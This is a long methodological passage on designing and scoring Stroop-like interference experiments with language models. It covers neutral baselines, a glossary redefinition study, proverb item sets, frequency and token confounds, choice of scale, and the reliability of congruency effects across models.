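The congruency effect is 150 milliseconds. Comparing each colour word with the neutral word on the same schedule gives 39 milliseconds of facilitation and 46 of interference. The other 65 milliseconds are the difference between the frequent and rare neutral pairs, which the meaning of the words cannot explain. Using only the rare neutral pairs as the baseline would have given 104 milliseconds of facilitation, and using only the frequent pairs would have given 111 milliseconds of interference.

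Curtis, De Wit and Kinoshita (2026), in *The primed Stroop is not a Stroop task*, avoided the problem by showing each colour word in only two colours, its own and one other. "Green", for example, appeared in green and red. They gave each neutral word the same two colours as a colour word of similar length and frequency, so "press" also appeared in green and red. Each trial type made up a third of the trials.

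Matching conditions is in some ways easier with a language model than with people. If every prompt starts a fresh conversation, the model cannot learn from earlier trials which words go together. The same sentence can also be used in every condition. The Hayling test uses different sentences in its two parts, as *Executive function abilities in cognitively healthy young and older adults* describes, presumably because people would remember the sentences they had just completed. Comparing the two parts therefore also means comparing different sentences.

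### Choosing the neutral stimulus

Rows of Xs and unrelated words give different estimates of interference, because people who answer aloud often name the ink colour of an unrelated word more slowly than that of a row of Xs. One explanation is task conflict, in which anything readable prompts people to read, and reading competes with naming the colour whatever the word means. Conflicting words and unrelated words both cause task conflict, but a row of Xs causes little. Interference measured against Xs therefore includes the delay caused by having something to read.

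Congruent words cause task conflict too, so the choice of baseline can reverse the sign of an effect. Parris and colleagues discuss an experiment by Augustinova and colleagues that used words that suggest a colour without naming it, such as "sky" printed in blue. When answering aloud, people responded to these words 11 milliseconds faster than to unrelated words, which looks like facilitation, but 33 milliseconds slower than to strings of repeated letters, which looks like interference. Spinelli (2023) notes that with some baselines facilitation equals or exceeds interference. The choice seems to matter less when people respond by pressing keys, and Curtis and colleagues consider it unresolved which baseline is best.

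Smaller mismatches, such as in first sound or word frequency, can matter as well. Lorentz and colleagues found that words such as "ocean" produced facilitation when compared with neutral words that begin differently, such as "dozen", but no significant facilitation or interference when the neutral words began with the same sound, such as "odor". Older studies reported that common words interfere more with colour naming than rare ones do, but several later studies with better controls found the opposite. Researchers therefore need to match words on frequency rather than guess the direction of its effect and correct for it.

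In a proverb experiment, the equivalent of a row of Xs would be a blank or a string of symbols in place of the proverb. This would remove the habitual completion, but it would also remove the grammar and leave the model no sentence to complete. An ordinary sentence that accepts the same endings is a better control.

### The reverse task

In Stroop's first experiment, now called the reverse task, people read the words and ignored the inks. Conflicting inks barely slowed reading, and MacLeod, in *The Stroop Effect*, treats the difference as no interference. The colour-naming task used the same sheet of conflicting words, so if mismatched words and inks were simply confusing to look at, they should have clearly slowed reading too.

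The neutral item has to change with the task. Stroop used coloured squares as the baseline for colour naming and black words as the baseline for reading. A reverse task for proverbs would keep the materials and swap the instruction. The prompt would tell the model to ignore the word "heavy" and give the usual ending of "Absence makes the heart grow". In the neutral version, the word to ignore would be one that could not end the sentence, such as "seven". If "heavy" interfered as much here as the proverb does in the main task, the interference would come from contradictory cues in general, not from the strength of the habit.

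### A glossary that redefines "doctor"

Wang follows the matching rule with unusual care in a glossary experiment that defines "doctor" as "forest". The neutral prompt replaces "doctor" with a weakly associated word, such as "class", in both the definition and the question. The target (the instructed answer) is "forest" in both prompts, and the distractor (the habitual answer) is "hospital".

The score is the log-probability margin between those answers. For a prompt x,

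S(x) = log P(target | x) − log P(distractor | x).

Wang uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7. A positive S means that the model prefers the instructed answer. Interference is the amount by which the conflict reduces that preference:

Δ = mean S(neutral) − S(conflict).

The mean is over six neutral words for each item. For the doctor item, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct has a mean neutral margin of 16.64 and a conflict margin of 8.03, so

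Δ = 16.64 − 8.03 = 8.61.

The familiar meaning of "doctor" therefore reduces the model's preference for "forest" by a factor of about 5,500. With "class" as the only neutral word, Δ would be only slightly different, at 8.75, but averaging over several neutral words reduces the effect of any one that happens to favour either answer.

The full set has 176 items. Wang wrote each in four ways: as the rule of a game, as a glossary entry, as a convention in a technical document and as a definition for one passage only. This gives 704 conflict prompts for each of 11 model settings, or 7,744 measurements. The settings are base and instruction-tuned versions of small open models from 2023 and 2024, with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

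The table gives the results for the four kinds of redefinition. The last column shows how much interference rises, in nats, for each additional nat of prior strength.

| Kind of redefinition | Example (distractor) | Items | Mean Δ | Measurements with Δ above zero | Slope on prior strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "small" means "big" ("tiny") | 80 | 1.16 | 70% | 0.026 |
| Arbitrary | "doctor" means "forest" ("hospital") | 36 | 3.97 | 92% | 0.202 |
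| Second sense or named thing | "jaguar" means "car" ("animal") | 30 | 2.66 | 86% | 0.150 |
| Technical term | "thread" means "process" ("sewing") | 30 | 2.54 | 84% | 0.185 |

Mean interference ranged from 1.31 nats in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 2.71 in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. It was positive for all four wordings, but the game-rule wording produced 3.15 nats and the technical-document wording only 1.75. The choice of wording could therefore nearly double the estimate for the same items. On antonyms, however, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had a mean of −0.63, so the familiar word slightly helped the instructed answer.

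The design's main strength is that the target and distractor stay fixed, so a general preference for "hospital" over "forest" affects both prompts. Wang also used the same pairs in experiments inside five of the models, copying activations from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt.

However, the neutral words may be too easy to redefine. Words such as "class", "slot" and "type" are natural placeholders, so a document that gives them a special meaning would hardly surprise a reader. Redefining "doctor" as "forest" is stranger. Some of the interference may therefore come from redefining any word with a definite meaning, much as interference measured against a row of Xs comes partly from having something to read. A stricter control would redefine an equally concrete but unrelated word, such as "candle", as "forest" and again compare "forest" with "hospital".

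Some redefinitions also agree with a habit. In one item, "Python" is redefined to mean "programming" and the distractor is "snake", but a model trained on a lot of code may well associate Python with programming already. Such an item is partly congruent, which would tend to reduce the measured interference.

Wang did not include fully congruent prompts, so the experiment measures interference but not facilitation. A congruent version would define "doctor" as "hospital" and calculate the margin of "hospital" over "forest". It would need its own neutral prompt, with "class" defined as "hospital", because the instructed answer would be different. Lorentz and colleagues needed two neutral baselines for a similar reason.

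### Measuring prior strength

If interference comes from habit, stronger habits should produce more of it. Wang measured prior strength with a prompt that contains no redefinition, such as "a word related to doctor is", and calculated

prior strength = log P(distractor) − log P(target).

Suppose that after this prompt a model gives "hospital" a probability of 0.09 and "forest" 0.0001. The prior strength is then log(0.09/0.0001) = log 900, or about 6.8 nats. The prompt uses the same relation phrase as the conflict prompt ("a word related to" or, for antonyms, "a synonym of"), so the two measurements differ only in the redefinition.

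Across all the data, each additional nat of prior strength went with 0.086 nats more interference. When Wang controlled for word frequency, token counts, wording, the kind of redefinition, and the model's family, size and tuning, the slope rose to 0.114, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.15. A more cautious analysis that allowed for differences between individual items and models gave the same slope but an interval from 0.01 to 0.21. Either slope is shallow. Prior strength varied by more than 20 nats across the items and models, which at 0.086 per nat corresponds to about 1.7 nats of interference.

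The slope for antonyms was only 0.026, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.235). One possible reason is that "small" is associated with both "tiny" and "big", so the familiar word supports the target as well as the distractor. Antonym items also use the phrase "a synonym of", and Wang notes that the experiment cannot separate the effect of this phrase from that of the antonyms. The null result matters because antonyms make up almost half of the items and are, in Wang's view, the closest to the Stroop task. Prior strength predicts interference for the other three kinds of redefinition, but it may not for every habit.

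Prior strength can also mean a model's confidence in the answer it would give without added context. *ClashEval* (2024) compares the mean token probability of a model's answer to a question with that of its answer when the prompt also contains a document. The probabilities were spread almost evenly without the document but strongly skewed with it, so the raw numbers were not directly comparable. Comparing the probabilities of two fixed words after the same prompt avoids much of this problem.

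### An illustrative proverb set

The small example set below applies these principles to proverbs. Its items would need checking on each model before use. The proverbs are paired so that their endings can be swapped, and each pair has a neutral sentence that either ending can complete.

| First saying (usual ending) | Second saying (usual ending) | Neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty is the best (policy) | Laughter is the best (medicine) | Kindness is the best |
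| Time is (money) | Knowledge is (power) | Land is |
| Actions speak louder than (words) | Blood is thicker than (water) | Nothing was cheaper than |
| Curiosity killed the (cat) | Don't put the cart before the (horse) | The painter sketched the |

The model receives every sentence twice, once with each ending as the instructed word. The first pair gives six prompts:

| Sentence | Instructed word "policy" | Instructed word "medicine" |
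|---|---|---|
| Honesty is the best | Congruent | Incongruent |
| Laughter is the best | Incongruent | Congruent |
| Kindness is the best | Neutral | Neutral |

Four pairs give 24 prompts, eight of each type. The target is always the instructed word and the distractor is the other word in the pair, so each word is the target once and the distractor once in every condition. Interference is the mean S of the neutral prompts minus that of the incongruent prompts. Facilitation is the mean S of the congruent prompts minus that of the neutral prompts.

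An invented example shows why the words need to swap roles. Suppose the instructed word's average margin is 6 nats in neutral prompts and 3 in incongruent ones, so the true interference is 3 nats, and "medicine" has a 1-nat advantage over "policy" in every prompt. The neutral margins are then 7 for "medicine" and 5 for "policy", and the incongruent margins are 4 and 2. Averaging over both words still gives an interference of 6 − 3 = 3 nats. But if the instructed word had always been "policy" in neutral prompts and "medicine" in incongruent ones, the estimate would have been 5 − 4 = 1 nat.

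The instruction should be the same in all 24 prompts, apart from the word it asks for. It could be "Complete the sentence with the word 'medicine', whether or not this is its usual ending. The word is not a typing error." *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026), a test with altered endings of Italian proverbs, includes an assurance similar to the last sentence because models often assumed that the user had made a mistake. The instruction should not mention the habitual ending. Telling a model to avoid "policy" would put that word into the prompt, which could make the model more likely to produce it. The word would also be added only in the incongruent condition, unless the other prompts mentioned it too.

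Each sentence also needs a measure of prior strength, obtained by giving the model the instruction "Complete the sentence" without specifying a word. *Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?* (2023) explains why the last word of a saying is a good test of memory. Someone who did not know the saying "no pain, no gain" could reasonably end it with "medication", so a model that supplies "gain" has probably memorised it. For a neutral sentence, the two endings should have similar probabilities. "Kindness is the best" may fail this check in models that give "medicine" a higher probability, in which case it should be replaced.

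Records of how people complete sentences can help researchers find neutral ones. Ren and Wang used a collection of 3,085 English sentences with the endings people had given. For each of 21 target words, they picked sentences that only 5 to 15 percent of people had completed with that word, so that it was possible but not expected. A researcher building a proverb set could look for sentences where both endings fall in this range. The final selection should still be based on the model's own probabilities, because its habits may differ from those of the people whose answers were recorded.

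Changing the text around a phrase can also alter the habit itself. In *MWE-ECL* (2026), an earlier passage of a document determines which sense of an expression is correct, and the text around the expression is neutral, supports that sense or supports a competing one. The experiment separately measures which sense models prefer without the earlier passage, so a researcher can tell whether a misleading cue made the passage harder to use or only strengthened the default. For proverbs, this means measuring prior strength again after even a small change to the sentence.

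### Word frequency, token counts and odd targets

Unequal word frequency can distort the results even when the target and distractor stay the same. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that language models fall back on the overall frequency of words when the context contains little information. In their analysis, the probability of a word w after a prompt x is approximately proportional to

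f(w)^λ × L(w),

where f(w) is the word's frequency in ordinary text, L(w) is the support it gets from the context, and λ measures how heavily the model relies on frequency. They varied the opening of a sentence that continued "we can find the", and λ grew as the opening went from "In the Louvre" to "In this world". It also stayed high throughout passages whose words they had shuffled.

Taking logarithms and subtracting shows what this does to the margin:

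S(x) = λ(x) × [log f(target) − log f(distractor)] + the difference in support from the context.

The frequency term cancels out of Δ if λ is the same in the neutral and conflict prompts, but λ may be higher in the neutral prompt because a neutral sentence is often less informative than a proverb. If the target is ten times rarer than the distractor, the bracket is −2.3. With a λ of 0.5 in the neutral prompt and 0.2 in the conflict prompt, frequency then changes Δ by 0.3 × −2.3, or about −0.7 nats, so Δ understates interference by that amount. A target more common than the distractor would inflate Δ instead. The distortion may be small when the instruction names the answer, because such an instruction is informative, but in Wang's regression a tenfold difference in frequency between target and distractor went with a change of 0.65 nats in interference. Using each word as the target in turn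 removes most of the problem, because the bracket is positive for one word and negative for the other.

The log-probability of a word is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a word that the model splits into several tokens often gets a lower total. Some researchers divide by the number of tokens, but this also shrinks any real effect on the longer word. The choice rarely mattered in Wang's data, but it reversed the result for antonyms in Mistral-7B-Instruct, where mean interference was 0.34 with sums and −0.59 with averages. The simplest solution is to use endings that are single tokens in every model under test.

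Even a single token may not be a whole word. Many models attach the space between words to the start of the next token, so a token does not show whether the word ends there. Suppose a model gives "fond" a probability of 0.9 and then gives "er" a probability of 0.8. Multiplying the token probabilities gives 0.9 for "fond" and 0.72 for "fonder", which add up to more than one. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) contains a proof that this can happen. The 0.9 covers every word that begins with "fond", so "fond" as a complete word can have at most 0.18. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) gives corrected formulas that need no extra run of the model. For proverbs, adding a full stop to both endings and including it in the score is usually enough, since the full stop marks the end of the word.

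Some targets are unlikely in any context. If the instruction were to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "carburettor", a low margin would reveal little about the proverb. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, correct for this by comparing the probability of each answer with its probability in a general prompt for the same task. In logarithms,

corrected score = log P(answer | full prompt) − log P(answer | general prompt).

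The correction helps when comparing items with different answers. It doesn't change Δ when the neutral and conflict prompts share a target and distractor, because it subtracts the same amount from both margins. Holtzman and colleagues also warn that different names for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", split the probability between them. "Too many cooks spoil the broth" is a poor item because a model may give some of the habitual completion's probability to "soup".

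A target word can be fine elsewhere but odd in one particular sentence, and neither the correction nor the exchange of words deals with this. "Don't put the cart before the cat" is strange partly because cats don't pull carts. A paraphrase can separate this oddness from the effect of the memorised wording. If "cat" scores just as low after "Never place the wagon in front of the", its low score comes mostly from the meaning, and the item should not count as a test of habit. "Honesty is the best medicine" is a better item because it makes sense to someone who has never heard the proverb.

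## Scoring the congruency effect

After matching the prompts, a researcher has to choose a score. The choice affects how large the congruency effect looks, and sometimes whether it appears.

### Response time and its substitutes

Conflict slows people down more than it reduces their accuracy. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) compares language models' results on 32 written flanker items with published human figures. People respond in about 300 to 500 milliseconds and get 93 to 96 percent of incongruent trials right, so most human studies concentrate on the delay. The models were almost perfect on congruent items but got only about 40 to 60 percent of incongruent ones right. The gap is large, but people show the effect least in accuracy. They can also protect their accuracy by slowing down, which a model that answers with its first token cannot do.

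A model computes each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, the successive stages of its network. The word after "Absence makes the heart grow" takes as many layers as the word after a neutral sentence. Response time depends on the hardware, prompt length and server load, not on the strength of a competing habit.

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, measured decision time in layers instead of milliseconds. They converted the model's internal state after each layer into provisional word probabilities and recorded the "time to decision", the layer from which the correct answer stayed ahead of a particular wrong one. For the capital of Illinois, for example, the correct answer is Springfield and the tempting wrong answer is Chicago. Across 18 base models, the decision generally came later when a question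 had a tempting wrong answer. Adding layer-by-layer measures to the final probabilities also improved predictions of human data, including response times. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, and the provisional probabilities are approximate because training optimises only the final output.

Models that reason in writing before they answer vary in how much they write. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people and six models made choices about content moderation. When both options contained the same slur, people took 31 percent longer and the models wrote 51 to 306 percent more reasoning. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a similar match on problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. The analysis had to correct for item length, which alone correlated at 0.67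 with human response times. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match on 50 items with invented words, although OpenAI's o4-mini did use more tokens on the items that took people longer. Reasoning length is therefore a possible extra measure for some tasks, but there is no reasoning to measure when a model simply completes a proverb with one word.

### Accuracy, intrusions, margins and free text

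Accuracy is the share of answers that match the instruction. It works for both people and models, but it treats all errors the same. The intrusion rate is the share of trials on which the answer is the habitual response, and the intrusion share is the share of errors that are intrusions. Suppose a model answers 100 incongruent prompts with the instructed word 60 times, the habitual word 30 times and other words 10 times. Its accuracy is 60 percent, its intrusion rate is 30 percent and its intrusion share is 30/40, or 75 percent. A researcher should also count the habitual word in neutral prompts, because a model may occasionally produce a common word such as "money" without a proverb to suggest it.

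The log-probability margin S, which compares the target with the distractor, can detect a change in preference even when the answer stays the same, but it ignores all other words. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways first-token scores can go wrong. The model may open with other text, such as "I believe the answer is A", or it may write "A" as an article rather than an option label.

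A chat model may also begin its answer to a proverb item with "Sure". If "heavy" has a probability of 0.0002 at that position and "fonder" has 0.00001, the margin is large, at 3 nats, even though the model is very unlikely to write either word next. Researchers can avoid this problem by prefilling the start of the model's reply, here with "Absence makes the heart grow", and scoring the next word.

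Calculating margins also requires token probabilities, and some software returns them only for the most probable tokens. *CogBattery* checked 51 models on a different task, and only 41 had both answer options among their top 20 tokens on at least 40 of the 80 items.

If a model always writes its most probable token, and that token is one of the candidates, its written answer will be the candidate with the highest probability. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, compared scoring by probability with scoring by written answer on 100 items, with the models sampling tokens according to their probabilities. The results of the two methods did not differ significantly for Llama 3.3 or GPT-4o. They can differ when the candidates have similar probabilities. A model that gives "heavy" a probability of 0.6 and "fonder" 0.4 passes a probability test every time but, when sampling,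 writes "fonder" in two runs out of five. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) formally analyzes such disagreements. Wang scored only fixed pairs of words, so the glossary experiment does not show how often a model would write "hospital".

Free text is closest to ordinary use but hardest to score. A search for the two endings would miscount an answer such as "The usual ending is 'fonder', but here it is 'heavy'", so someone has to judge what the model meant. If the judge is another language model, its mistakes weaken the measured effect. Suppose it reverses a fraction e of correct verdicts, equally often in every condition. Then

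measured effect = (1 − 2e) × true effect.

The first automatic grading of *Inverse IFEval* had a 12 percent error rate, which would shrink a true congruency effect of 37 percentage points to 28. The improved version's 2 percent error rate would shrink it to about 36. A judge may also have the habit being tested and accept "fonder" too readily, which would reduce the measured effect further. Researchers should check a sample of verdicts from each condition by hand.

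### Ceilings, floors and the choice of scale

Accuracy and the margin can give very different pictures of the same change. If a model chooses only between the target and the distractor, the probability of the target is

P(target) = 1 / (1 + e^(−S)).

In Wang's "doctor" item, S fell by 8.61 nats. The table shows how this fall changes the target's probability, and how the same fall would change it from two invented starting points.

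| Neutral margin | Conflict margin | P(target), neutral | P(target), conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.64 | 8.03 | above 99.99% | 99.97% |
| 4.00 | −4.61 | 98.2% | 1.0% |
| −4.00 | −12.61 | 1.8% | below 0.001% |

A researcher who measured only accuracy would see almost no interference in the "doctor" item and a near-total loss of accuracy in the item that starts at 4 nats. The item that starts at −4 nats is so close to the floor that conflict can hardly lower its accuracy.

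Psychologists measure the probability of a response because it reflects something they cannot observe, such as the strength of a memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, pointed out that their conclusions therefore depend on how the unobserved quantity maps onto the probability. This matters most for interactions, which are differences between differences, such as a larger congruency effect in one model than in another.

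An interaction is removable if it disappears under some change of scale that keeps all scores in the same order. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates why scale matters with a 100-kilometre car journey. Driving 10 kilometres per hour faster saves 30 minutes if the starting speed is 40, but only about 14 if it is 60. Similarly, in a standard model of decision-making, an increase in response time from 300 to 350 milliseconds reflects a much larger change in the quality of the evidence than an increase from 600 to 650. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* extends this concern to yes-or-no outcomes and to scales with a floor and a ceiling.

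Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 95 percent on congruent trials to 85 percent on incongruent ones, and another's falls from 80 to 60. In percentage points, the weaker model has twice the congruency effect. On the log-odds scale, where an accuracy of p becomes log[p/(1 − p)], the order reverses: the stronger model falls by 1.21 and the weaker one by 0.98. The order cannot reverse when the range between one model's two accuracies lies inside the other's. For example, a fall from 95 to 60 is larger than a fall from 90 to 80 on every scale where higher accuracy gets a higher score.

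Accuracy is the natural scale for estimating how often users will get the wrong word. The margin is better for measuring how far a habit shifts a model's preference, because it can still change when the answer is almost certain. A researcher should choose the main scale before seeing the results and report the other as well. If accuracy is the main scale, a short pilot can identify items that are too easy or too hard to reveal an effect.

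### Stroop, flanker and go/no-go results

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues gave text versions of three interference tasks to 54 open-weight models from 23 families, ranging from 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. In the written Stroop task, a label states the colour in place of ink, and the model must name that colour and ignore the word. The flanker task uses rows of arrows. In the go/no-go task, the model must write PRESS for one colour and WITHHOLD otherwise. The human figures come from more than 500 people who did the original tasks on a computer.

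The results in the table are percentages. Each gap is the models' figure minus the human figure, in percentage points, with a 95 percent interval where available.

| Measure | People | Models | Gap, all 54 models | Gap, 9 models with at least 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop, rise in errors with conflict | 5.1 | 37.1 | 32.0 (24.7 to 44.8) | 4.3 (−3.1 to 14.2) |
| Stroop, intrusion rate on incongruent trials | 4.2 | 37.6 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
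| Flanker, rise in errors with conflict | 5.9 | 12.5 | 6.5 (−0.6 to 13.7) | 10.0 |
| Go/no-go, presses on no-go trials | 21.4 | 25.4 | 4.0 (−6.5 to 19.1) | −21.4 |

Hou and colleagues call the rise in Stroop errors interference, but it is strictly a congruency effect because their Stroop task has no neutral trials. The effect is larger in models than in people on both of the usual scales, but the ratio depends on the scale. It is about seven in percentage points and about two in log-odds, where average accuracy falls by 2.31 for models and 1.19 for people. Another scale could in principle make the two effects equal, and so remove the interaction, because the two groups' accuracy ranges barely overlap. But that scale would have to count the fall in people's accuracy from 97.6 to 92.5 percent as equal to the fall in models' accuracy from 92.6 to 55.5 percent.

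Intrusions made up 56 percent (4.2/7.5) of people's errors on incongruent trials, compared with about 84 percent for the models. The task appears to use only three colours. If so, each incongruent trial has two wrong answers, one of which is the word, and about half of random errors would be intrusions. The human share is only slightly higher than that and is based on few errors, some of which may be hurried slips of the finger. Both shares are ratios of group averages, so they may differ from the share for a typical person or model.

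The tasks also differ. People saw coloured ink, whereas the models read two colour words and had to pick the right one. Confusion about which word was the label could produce the same intrusions as a habit of reading. Hou and colleagues did not test people on the text versions, so any difference in results between people and models could be due to the form of the task.

The gap was much smaller in the nine largest models, none of which reasoned before answering. Three of them had a larger congruency effect than people, and the average gap was 4.3 points, with an interval that includes zero. Four had a higher intrusion rate than people, and the average gap was 8.9 points, for which *CogBattery* gives no interval. These results do not establish that large models match people, because a sample of nine models from six families is too small to rule out a 14-point gap in the congruency effect.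 *CogBattery* also did not test any closed models, which include the strongest models of 2026.

In the flanker results, including models that scored near chance made the difference between models' and people's congruency effects look smaller. A model that guesses has no congruency effect, because its accuracy is the same whether the neighbours agree or conflict with the target. Only 18 of the 54 models scored reliably above chance on congruent trials. Among those 18, the gap with people was 31.9 points, compared with 6.5 in the full set. Using the same congruent scores to choose models and calculate the effect could exaggerate the gap, but it was just as large when Hou and colleagues used separate trials for the two steps. A model could still score above chance on congruent trials by copying the neighbours.

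None of the nine largest models pressed on any no-go trial in the go/no-go task. People press on these trials partly because they have to respond quickly, and the text version has no deadline. Since all nine models avoided this error completely, the task cannot measure differences in control between them.

### Repeated runs, wordings and related models

Hou and colleagues took one answer per trial at temperature zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The probability of the target over the distractor depends on S/T, the margin divided by the temperature. With a margin of 1 nat, the model picks the target 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 percent at 0.5, and always at zero. At temperature zero, therefore, conflict lowers accuracy only on items where it pushes the margin below zero.

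Repeating a prompt at temperature zero adds almost no information, since the answer should be the same each time. It sometimes differs, though. When Hou and colleagues reran a test of confidence with the same software and weights, a little over 95 percent of responses matched. At higher temperatures, repeated runs show how much the answer to one prompt varies, but they cannot replace new items or wordings.

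The choice of wording can nearly double the measured interference, as it did in Wang's experiment. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), which measures stereotypes in language models, uses a check that would work here too. It randomly splits the paraphrases of each item into two halves, calculates a score from each half, and repeats the split 200 times to see whether the items rank in the same order in both halves.

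Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) compares 20 answers to each question with 20 answers to the same question after some irrelevant text. Overall accuracy can stay about the same while individual answers change. On MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam, the size of the shift on each question correlated at 0.73 on average between random halves of the trials, so the shifts were not just noise. But they were almost uncorrelated between models, so the irrelevant text affected different questions in different models. A researcher who tests proverbs should report how many items changed in each direction between the neutral and incongruent prompts, because accuracy would not change if conflict turned ten correct answers into errors and ten errors into correct answers.

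The number of answers can greatly overstate the amount of evidence. Wang's 7,744 measurements come from only 176 items, each with 44 combinations of wording and model. If measurements of the same item have a correlation of ρ and each item has m of them, the effective sample size for an average is roughly

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If measurements of the same item had a correlation of only 0.1, the 7,744 measurements would be equivalent to about 1,460 independent ones, and the standard error would be 2.3 times as large as one calculated by assuming independence. Wang allowed for this correlation by clustering the standard errors by item.

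Related models raise the same difficulty, because members of a family usually share much of their training data and methods. Hou and colleagues calculated their intervals by drawing whole families at random, with replacement, 5,000 times. A regression can allow for both items and families. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which tests models on questions in English and in other languages, fits one on the log-odds scale. A simplified version for the congruency effect would be

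log[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ × conflict + item effect + family effect,

where p is the probability of a correct answer, conflict is 1 for an incongruent prompt and 0 for a congruent one, and β₁ is the change in log-odds caused by conflict. The size of the conflict effect should also be free to vary between items and families. Otherwise the regression would treat the effect as the same everywhere and make β₁ look more precise than it is.

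### Can the effect rank models?

An effect can be almost universal and still be a poor way to tell individuals apart. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested students on several tasks twice, three weeks apart, with 240 trials per condition in the Stroop and flanker tasks. The Stroop effect is among the most dependable in psychology, and a large project that repeated well-known experiments found it in every attempt. But dependable in this sense means that nearly everyone shows the effect. To rank people, a test must put them in the same order each time. Hedge and colleagues measured this with

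reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance).

Reliability is low when people have nearly the same congruency effect, even if the effect is measured precisely. The reliability of the Stroop effect in response times was 0.60 in one group of students and 0.66 in another. For the flanker effect it was 0.40 and 0.57, and for false alarms on the go/no-go task it was 0.76 in both groups.

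Subtraction makes the problem worse. In the first group, flanker response times had a reliability of 0.74 on congruent trials and 0.66 on incongruent ones, yet the difference between them had only 0.40. People who are fast in one condition tend to be fast in the other, so subtraction removes much of what distinguishes them and keeps the measurement error from both conditions. If two scores vary equally, each has a reliability of 0.7 and they correlate at 0.5, the reliability of their difference is

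(0.7 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.5) / (2 − 2 × 0.5) = 0.4.

The paradox can be avoided. *On the reliability of behavioral measures of cognitive control* cites reliabilities between 0.80 and 0.90 for the Stroop effect, although these come from comparing two halves of one test rather than sessions weeks apart. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes tasks modified to encourage people to process the conflicting information. Modified versions of a flanker task and a combined Simon and Stroop task gave reliable individual scores in fewer than 100 trials.

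Language models can be easier to rank than students, partly because they do not get tired or remember the last session. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found correlations of at least 0.965 between runs of a questionnaire, but this measures only how consistently the same models answer the same questions. Sets of models can also vary far more than a class of students. If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points for models' true congruency effects and 2 points for measurement error, reliability is 400/(400 + 4), or 0.99. Among leading models whose true effects have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same error gives a reliability of 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. A test that separates small models from large ones may therefore be useless for ranking the best few.

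A researcher can check the reliability of the congruency effect by calculating it for each model on two random halves of the items and correlating the results across models. Because each half has fewer items than the full test, the correlation r understates the full test's reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), corrects for this, raising a correlation of 0.6 to 0.75. The calculation should include only the models the researcher wants to rank, because adding a few very weak models could raise the correlation without making the order of the strong ones any more certain.

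Even a reliable ranking may depend on which score is used. Among the students Hedge and colleagues tested, the Stroop effect in response times correlated at only 0.28 with the Stroop effect in errors, or about 0.51 after correction for unreliability. Rankings of models by accuracy and by margin could differ in the same way. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) argues that the intended use of a test should determine which components of the score define the ranking. A ranking by congruency effect alone would put a model that guesses on every trial near the top, so the ranking should include only models that do well on congruent and neutral trials.

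## Telling interference from misunderstanding, misperception and refusal

Besides habit, a wrong answer on an incongruent trial may come from the model misunderstanding the task, taking the instruction for a mistake or declining to answer. Each of these can also produce a congruency effect. The table lists the main explanations, a check for each and the results to expect if that explanation is correct.

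| Explanation | Check | Expected results |
|---|---|---|
| The model misunderstood the instruction | Add neutral trials and compare the answers with those that other tasks would require | Neutral accuracy as low as incongruent accuracy, with errors that fit another task |
| It misread the stimulus | Ask for each part of the item separately | Errors on neutral trials too, spread over several wrong answers |
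| It took the instruction for a mistake | Confirm that the odd answer is intentional | Far fewer errors after the confirmation |
| It declined to answer | Count refusals separately | Normal accuracy among the answers it gave |
| It recognised the test | Write new items of the same design | A different congruency effect on published and new items |
| It lost the goal | Ask for the rule and add reminders | Correct statements of the rule, but errors on neutral trials too |
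| The habit won the competition | Measure prior strength | Accurate neutral trials, with errors mostly where the habit is strongest |

### Which task is the model doing?

In an n-back task, people see letters one at a time and decide whether each one matches the letter n steps earlier. Psychologists use it to measure working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using. Gong and colleagues (2024) gave the task to GPT-3.5. Its accuracy fell steeply from 1-back to 3-back, and they concluded that its working memory could hold about three items, much like a person's.

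Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, asked whether models that fail n-back tasks are doing the right task. They used the same 50 sequences of 24 letters for each value of n and put a complete worked example before each sequence. The models had to name both letters they compared, as in "a and k are different", so each answer showed which earlier letter the model had picked. All eight models were perfect at 1-back. At 2-back, four of them picked the right letter no more than 15 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2 27B did so about half the time, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 99 percent of the time.

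Hu and Lewis then gave the models 2-back instructions and measured the probability each model assigned to three sets of answers, those correct for 1-back, 2-back and 3-back. Qwen 1.5 14B, the weakest model, assigned the highest probability to the 1-back answers even after the worked example. Gemma 2 27B assigned the highest probability to the 2-back answers only with the example, and Llama 3.1 70B did so from the instructions alone. A person who gave 1-back answers throughout would seem to have misunderstood the task, and Hu and Lewis draw the same conclusion about the weakest models.

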